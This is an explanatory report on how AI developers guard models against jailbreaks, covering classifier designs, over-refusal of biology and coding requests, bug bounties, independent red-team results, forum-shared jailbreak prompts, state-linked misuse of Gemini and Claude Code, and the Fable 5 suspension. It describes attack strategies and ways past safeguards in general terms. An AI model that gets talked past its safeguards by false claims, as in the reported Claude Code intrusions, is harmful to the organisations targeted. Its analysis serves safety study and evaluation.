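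The two-stage system saves computation by running a small classifier on all traffic and passing only about 10% of it to the large one. If the small classifier uses a third as much computation, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the large one would use alone. Newer classifier models and faster software reduced computation further. The small classifier can tolerate many false alarms because it never refuses anything itself.

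The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads activations that the protected model has already computed:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

The vector $\psi_t$ holds the model's activations at token t, W and b are the probe's learned parameters, and σ converts the result into a probability. On the open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe would need roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

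Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Two conversations may begin identically and only one of them turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared beginning, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers get round this by giving each token's loss the weight

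$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar{z}_s/\tau)}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With τ at 1 and scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last token gets about 99% of the weight. The probe therefore loses little by treating a harmless beginning as harmless, but pays heavily for a confident false alarm.

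The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, and the system then combines their scores with nearly equal weight. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they do better together than either does alone. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, but no universal one. At the old design's rate, the 198,000 attempts against it would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks. If attempts are independent, a system no better than the old design would still have one or none about 12% of the time. The combined results for the three new systems, eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, are stronger evidence for the change they share, which is reading the prompt and the reply together.

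Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the January 2025 experiment. In the newer comparison, the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one, whose clearest gain is its low compute use.

### Why rare harm means many false alarms

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but harmful requests may be much rarer. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

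$$\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}} = \frac{99}{99 + 10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

where π is the share of all requests that are harmful, TPR is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and FPR is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Catching the last harmful request would barely change the result. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

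Most users would not notice 10,000 blocks in 10 million requests, but the blocks would fall unevenly. If 1% of the requests concern biology and all the false alarms fall on them, the filter blocks one biology question in ten. A company might still accept this rate, because a blocked homework question does very little harm compared with a biological weapon.

Anthropic accepted a much worse ratio when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company's tests had suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model, so users still get an answer. SecurityWeek reported early data showing that at least 95% of all sessions involved no such switch, but biologists would have been switched much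 more often than the average user.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 can now help with most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained little.

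Legitimate work can look dangerous. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Anthropic therefore keeps a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks. Narrowing the margin reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. Teaching the classifier finer distinctions can avoid that tradeoff. Anthropic says the new classifier makes finer distinctions and still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. But the announcement doesn't include the share of harmful requests missed before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from letting more of them through.

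Anthropic has accepted more false alarms in cybersecurity. It acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a classifier it added after the model's suspension in June flags more harmless coding requests. The company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at cyberattacks.

### What a bounty can show

Anthropic and OpenAI now run ongoing bounties for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions without triggering moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological threats.

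A successful entry gives a rough idea of how much work it took one person to find a weakness. What an unclaimed prize shows depends on how long people tried. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and ITPro quotes the company as saying that outside testing organisations failed too. If people find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is

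$$e^{-rT}$$

If finding a jailbreak takes an average of 334 hours of work, a 1,000-hour bounty still has a 5% chance of finding none. A bounty that finds none can therefore rule out very easy jailbreaks, but not ones that would take a small team a couple of weeks.

The formula treats every hour as equal, which makes the defence look stronger. If Anthropic had stopped the public challenge after five days, nobody would have won it. The attackers' skill also matters. In the bounty for the two-stage system, no jailbreak got answers to all eight questions, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

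Pay may affect who takes part. The invited bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour of work and the public challenge about $15, and most participants presumably earned nothing. Specialists can earn more elsewhere, and people who want to use a jailbreak for crime have a reason not to report it. In the invited bounty, half-detailed answers earned full payment, so participants had no financial reason to look for more detailed ones.

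Confidentiality makes the newer programmes harder to assess. Participants in both companies' continuing bounties must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic forbids its participants to reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after it has fixed the problem. These rules help keep working attacks from spreading, but the public must rely on the companies to learn what participants found.

### Watching more than one request

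In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported an automated attack that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty.

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop such attacks, and advises companies to monitor patterns across many requests. A filter that checks each exchange separately handles an account's thousandth suspicious request the same way as its first, whereas counting those requests can reveal unusual activity even when it's unclear which one is dangerous.

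Counting a user's flags also helps with the base-rate problem. A user might send 50 harmless requests a day through a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one that day is about 5%, but the chance of three or more is about one in 50,000. Three flags in a day are therefore much stronger evidence of an attack than one.

False alarms cluster among certain users. A microbiologist might trigger several in one morning, so repeated flags are a better reason for a closer look than for an automatic ban. An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts, so a monitor has to compare accounts as well as requests. The same comparison might reveal someone who collects a forbidden answer in harmless-looking pieces, a problem that Glukhov and colleagues raised about filters that check one exchange at a time.

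UK AISI cautioned that its researchers used accounts the companies had exempted from bans, and that repeated flags on an ordinary account would probably have ended the attack. It also noted that the method took months to develop, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to stop people with less skill, less time and fewer attempts.

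Both companies have since added protections against this particular attack. The institute withheld the code and some details to keep the method from spreading.

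## Independent tests of models in service

The companies keep most of their bounty results confidential, so the public depends on outside testers to compare safeguards across companies. Some testers measure hours of expert work, while others measure dollars or the share of attempts that succeed, and a model's rank depends partly on the measure used.

### Expert hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of testing. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax was small.

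The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The newer one took over seven hours and required the expert to develop a new jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That claim generalises from two unnamed systems, and the 10-minute result mostly reflects the older system's failure to block an attack that was already public.

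The institute stresses how uneven progress has been. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Across different companies' latest models, the time needed for a jailbreak ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Companies often build classifiers for one category of misuse and leave the rest to refusal training. Biological weapons are a relatively easy category to guard because few harmless requests resemble the worst ones.

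Open models have improved much less. According to the summary of Davies's talk, they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. This is consistent with the results of Struppek and colleagues, whose three simple attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked at least 98% of the time.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. UK AISI compared each model's resistance to attacks from a public competition with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences. This result seems to conflict with Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable targets were harder to jailbreak, though early Llama models were exceptions in their study.

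Davies calls the time it takes to break a model a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The institute's testers have also improved along with the defences, so a new model that takes as long to break as the last one may still have better safeguards. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability with the cyber safeguards switched off, so it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

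### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the leading closed models of four companies in the summer of 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker chose another 500.

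Language models generated the 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Outside experts reviewed half of them. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. The remaining combinations had to succeed on half of 24 new requests before the researchers tested them on all 72. A jailbreak that the judge would pass on 75% of requests would have a less than 3% chance of being wrongly dropped at the first screen.

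| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Average cost per jailbreak (random) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited known weak points more effectively rather than found new kinds of weakness.

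Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had no universal jailbreaks. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models in the table.

The judge, a small OpenAI model, scored whether a response complied, whether it was relevant and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 responses to check it. The judge wrongly passed 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those errors fell evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would score

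$$0.90 \times 0.764 + 0.10 \times 0.023 \approx 0.69$$

and would miss the 75% bar. In biology, the judge missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would average about 67%. The errors can't be perfectly even, because ten biology jailbreaks did pass on Grok 4.3. But the counts are probably too low, and the lack of biology jailbreaks may partly reflect the judge.

The zeros for Claude and GPT are harder to explain this way. Human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Because the sample contained none, it is also unknown how often the judge would miss a successful jailbreak on these companies' models.

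### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total spent on random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, presents the $58 as the cost of an attack that worked in every domain, which the full results don't support.

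An attacker needs only one jailbreak but also has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for someone who tries combinations in random order, screens each one cheaply and fully tests only the survivors:

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\big[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\big] \cdot \frac{|V|}{W} \cdot R$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt, $K_1$ is the number of attempts in the screen (8), K is the number in a full test (103), and $\bar{s}$ is the share of combinations that survive the screen. |V| is the number of combinations, W is roughly the number expected to pass both stages, and R raises the cost if the successful combinations are nearly alike. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations survive the screen, one in 50 is universal, and R is 1. Each combination takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker tries 50 combinations,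 so the cost is about $44.

By this estimate, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 outside biology, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. The estimate for Grok in cyber is $206, whereas the simple average is $24. Changing the assumptions alters the dollar amounts but not the ranking of the models.

The factor R is debatable because, if an attacker tries combinations in random order, the expected number of attempts before a success depends on how many combinations work, regardless of how similar they are. The formula also uses the price of an attempt directly, so a model would appear twice as hard to break if its company doubled its API prices. The estimate leaves out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit and the risk of losing an account. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that, for attackers without their tools, the figures indicate relative difficulty and not an actual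 price.

### What zero in 1,000 allows

A failure to find any universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations puts an upper limit on how common they are. If a share p of combinations were universal, the chance of drawing none would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1000} \approx \frac{3}{1000}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, n independent trials without a success give 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/n. Up to 0.3% of the combinations could therefore still be universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or as many as 300,000 out of 100 million.

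FAR.AI put this limit into its cost formula and got a minimum of about $14,200 for the average cost of random search. A lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same minimum in biology, and this figure can't be used to rank Fable 5 against Sol.

The tests also left out attacks that change in response to the target, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. UK AISI's February 2026 attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers is one example. Timm and colleagues say such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so the zeros apply only to attacks fixed in advance.

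FAR.AI treats resistance to these fixed attacks as a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily found jailbreak of this type reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The recommended defences include filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors of the model's reasoning or activations. Other companies already use such defences, so failing the standard is good evidence of a fixable weakness, though a model that passes may still be insecure. FAR.AI argues that all leading models need to pass, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. This argument is strongest when the two models are about equally capable.

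### One prompt or a conversation

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*). It sent each model 2,006 single prompts. Across all 15 models, it also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for seven of the models, including Amazon's two Nova models.

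| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were equally vulnerable to single-prompt attacks, but attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded 11 times as often against Grok as against Nova.

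The number of turns may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests seem to cover different topics. Profanity and hate speech were among the weakest areas in the single-prompt test, while the conversations included topics such as murder and bomb threats. A model that refuses violent content more reliably than profanity could do better in the conversations for that reason alone.

The two Grok rows are a cleaner comparison because they cover the same model in the same tests. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Success rates varied far more between models than between attack strategies. The five conversational strategies had average success rates of 20% to 30%, but for each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

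Cisco's researchers chose many of the prompts because they had worked well before, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary misuse succeeds. They also tested models through the API, without the extra instructions and filters of a finished product. Cisco sells such filters and stands to gain from a finding that every model remains vulnerable, which is a reason for other testers to repeat the work.

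In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article's headline also gives a success rate of 88%. This matches the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast across all topics in the May tests, so it may not apply to biological weapons or to the three chatbots.

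### Thousands of attackers

Public competitions bring in far more people than an institute can employ. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held one from 16 to 27 November 2026 and reports the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models without knowing which model was which. They succeeded 157,308 times, or about once every 36 messages. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once.

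Among the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, the success rate per message ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every message had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about six messages for a 50% chance of breaking Nemotron and about 230 for Terra. Real attackers differ in skill, and someone who finds a trick can use it repeatedly, so these figures give only a rough idea of the gap. A success here means one harmful answer, which is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

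### Models released in November 2026

Gray Swan also tests new models with its own private sets of jailbreak attacks. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of success for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The corresponding figures were 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. All three are fairly resistant by this measure, though an attacker can try more than once.

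SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much test results depend on the version tested. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had early access to several versions. With OpenAI's biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, while versions with the full production safeguards refused them all. Testing only the production version would not have revealed that the refusals depended almost entirely on one layer of safeguards. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

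Results can also change after release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models gave steady results on the same biology prompts from early October to early November. But one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%.

### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Attacker | Result | Adapts to the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
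| UK AISI | Experts | Hours to a universal jailbreak | Yes |
| FAR.AI | 1,500 fixed combinations | Universal jailbreaks and their cost | No |
| Cisco, single prompts | 2,006 fixed prompts | Share that succeed | No |
| Cisco, multi-turn | Conversations | Share of attacks that succeed | Yes |
| Gray Swan's contest | 4,508 people | Successes per message | Yes |

Changing only the definition of success can reverse a ranking of models. If every one of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations works on 60% of requests to one model, that model has an average success rate of 60% but no universal jailbreaks. If one combination works on 80% of requests to another model and the rest never work, that model has one universal jailbreak but an average success rate of about 0.05%. The first model is worse if the concern is casual misuse, and the second is worse if the concern is an attacker who needs dozens of reliable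 answers.

This helps explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two later Claude models, even though attacks in Cisco's conversations succeeded 11% to 16% of the time against the five earlier ones. A 16% success rate is far below FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak. Cisco also covered many topics that Anthropic's classifiers were not meant to block, whereas FAR.AI tested weapons and cyberattacks, where companies have invested most.

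Most of these tests don't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that does. It combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on similar harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services, and open models without added classifiers, because a motivated attacker would leave them out. The index therefore compares what an attacker would face, but a gap between an open and a closed model may come from classifiers rather than the models' training.

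Hours, dollars and success rates also barely distinguish a jailbreak for trivial content from one for dangerous content. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, much as security teams already grade software flaws.

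## Jailbreaks after release: misuse reports and the Fable 5 suspension

### Prompts collected from online forums

In 2023, people could usually copy a jailbreak from a website. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and several websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from users' labels.

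Most of the people posting jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 632 shared only one. But 28 accounts revised and posted jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and moved on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger families, which include the DAN prompts, lasted 208 days on average. The researchers suggest that people copy and revise prompts that work and soon forget the others. Some of the difference comes from family size alone, because a family with more posts is likely to have an earlier first post and a later last one.

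Public collections also miss prompts that people keep private. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, where the developer might notice.

The researchers tested 55 jailbreak prompts from the larger families on six models, using 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's policy restricted. On GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best reached 99.8%. Five exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. However, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. The topics included political lobbying and legal advice, so many of the successes were fairly harmless.

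After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. When the researchers changed some of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The update had apparently blocked particular wordings more effectively than the trick behind them. The models tested are now long out of date, but developers can still leave old prompts unblocked, as FAR.AI found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026.

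### Misuse that developers have caught

Shen and colleagues counted the prompts people posted but did not track how they were used. Evidence of actual misuse comes mainly from the companies that run the models, because they can examine suspicious conversations and connect them to accounts.

In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that government-backed hackers had tried simple rewording and publicly available jailbreak prompts on Gemini, without success. In November, the team described a hacker, whom Google linked to China, who asked Gemini for help with exploiting a compromised system. Gemini refused at first, but gave useful information after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition.

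Anthropic reported a more serious case the same month. A group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group had told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Claude carried out most of the operation, though it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

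The attackers in these two cases lied about who they were and why they were asking. Training a model to refuse every such request would also block real security testers and competition entrants. A false claim of authority was also one of the attacks that almost always worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Checking who the user is would address this deception more directly than further refusal training.

Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Suppose a company catches 20 groups misusing its model. The true number is 25 if it detects 80% of them and 400 if it detects 5%. A rise in reported cases may therefore mean more misuse or better detection. Companies also rarely say how many people tried the same thing and failed, so readers usually can't calculate a success rate from these reports. Misuse of an open model on a private computer is unlikely to appear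 in them, because the developer never sees the conversation.

### Fable 5 from release to return

In June 2026, a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a major model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic knew of no harm the jailbreak had caused. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had the same abilities.

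| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

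The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

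According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from the day of the order, complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Both accounts may be accurate, in which case officials expected a quick repair from a company that didn't think it had seen evidence of a serious problem.

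### Whether the bypass exposed anything dangerous

The officials' position is known mostly second-hand. CNAS reports that the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the researchers had apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Given what Mythos 5 could do, officials had some reason to worry that a method exposing a few flaws might expose worse ones.

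Anthropic replied that the bypass had given the researchers nothing new. It tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic had said on 12 June that public models could find the flaws without a jailbreak.

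If these results are right, they are strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because flaws that every model can find show little about what the strongest model could do with the same prompt and a harder target. Testing that would mean using the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account gives results only for the flaws in the report.

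The exploit code also complicates Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work. The company's first statement mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it included the code in its account on 30 June. Anthropic later published the four categories that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
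| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic has better controls on who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

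Under Anthropic's later list, finding the flaws described in Amazon's report is low-risk if other models can also find them. But developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks their automatic generation. By that list, the safeguards had probably let through code they should have blocked, even if a weaker model could have written it.

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much dangerous behaviour they expose in these categories. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one exposes a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one exposes a class of them. Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June to be minor.

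### Claims of wider jailbreaks

VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have got Fable 5 to answer questions on sensitive topics in cybersecurity and chemistry. Anthropic denied that the posts proved a real jailbreak. Screenshots can show that a model wrote something, but establishing a universal jailbreak would require trying the same method on many harmful requests and checking the answers.

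There is better evidence that skilled testers made some progress. Citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, CNAS reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal, and Anthropic said on 12 June and again on 30 June that no tester had found a universal one. A later FAR.AI search of 1,500 fixed combinations of techniques also found none for Fable 5.

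### The demand for a model that nobody can jailbreak

Anthropic objected to the order partly because of the precedent. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models. Applied consistently, that standard would require a model with no jailbreaks at all, which Anthropic suspected no developer could currently build.

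The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but outside experts broadly agree. CNAS explains that a model learns from a limited set of examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. Better examples make it more accurate, but it will always get some requests wrong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary for security professionals, likewise describes jailbreaks as a problem that nobody will ever fully solve.

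Test results support this reasoning, although it is not a mathematical proof about every possible model. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. According to CNAS, the institute found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours in April 2026.

Officials could still reasonably object that a model with unusually dangerous abilities needs unusually strong protection. Anthropic partly agrees. It said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. For Fable 5, it aimed to make all but narrow jailbreaks difficult and to detect successful attacks quickly. For that purpose, it keeps customers' data for 30 days, which it says some customers dislike. CNAS similarly recommends that officials judge how dangerous a particular jailbreak is and choose a response to match, from a patch to identity checks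 to a full suspension.

### The filter that ended the suspension

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic says that when an attempt does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The last point matters because an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed eventually, even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of working. But if an account triggered the classifier dozens of times, Anthropic would have many chances to notice it through monitoring.

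The 99% figure also applies to only one known technique. Anthropic did not publish results for attackers who revised the technique to avoid the new classifier.

Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that CAISI did its review before the controls were lifted. If CAISI already thought highly of the original safeguards, the suspension looks more like a reaction to a single failure than a judgement on their overall quality. But CAISI's view reached the public through Anthropic, without the test results behind it.

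The fix caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The company seems to have reduced the problem since. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

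Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce". The settlement did not establish when the government would suspend a model again.

### A scale for severity

Officials and Anthropic had disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no shared way to measure it. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for this, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

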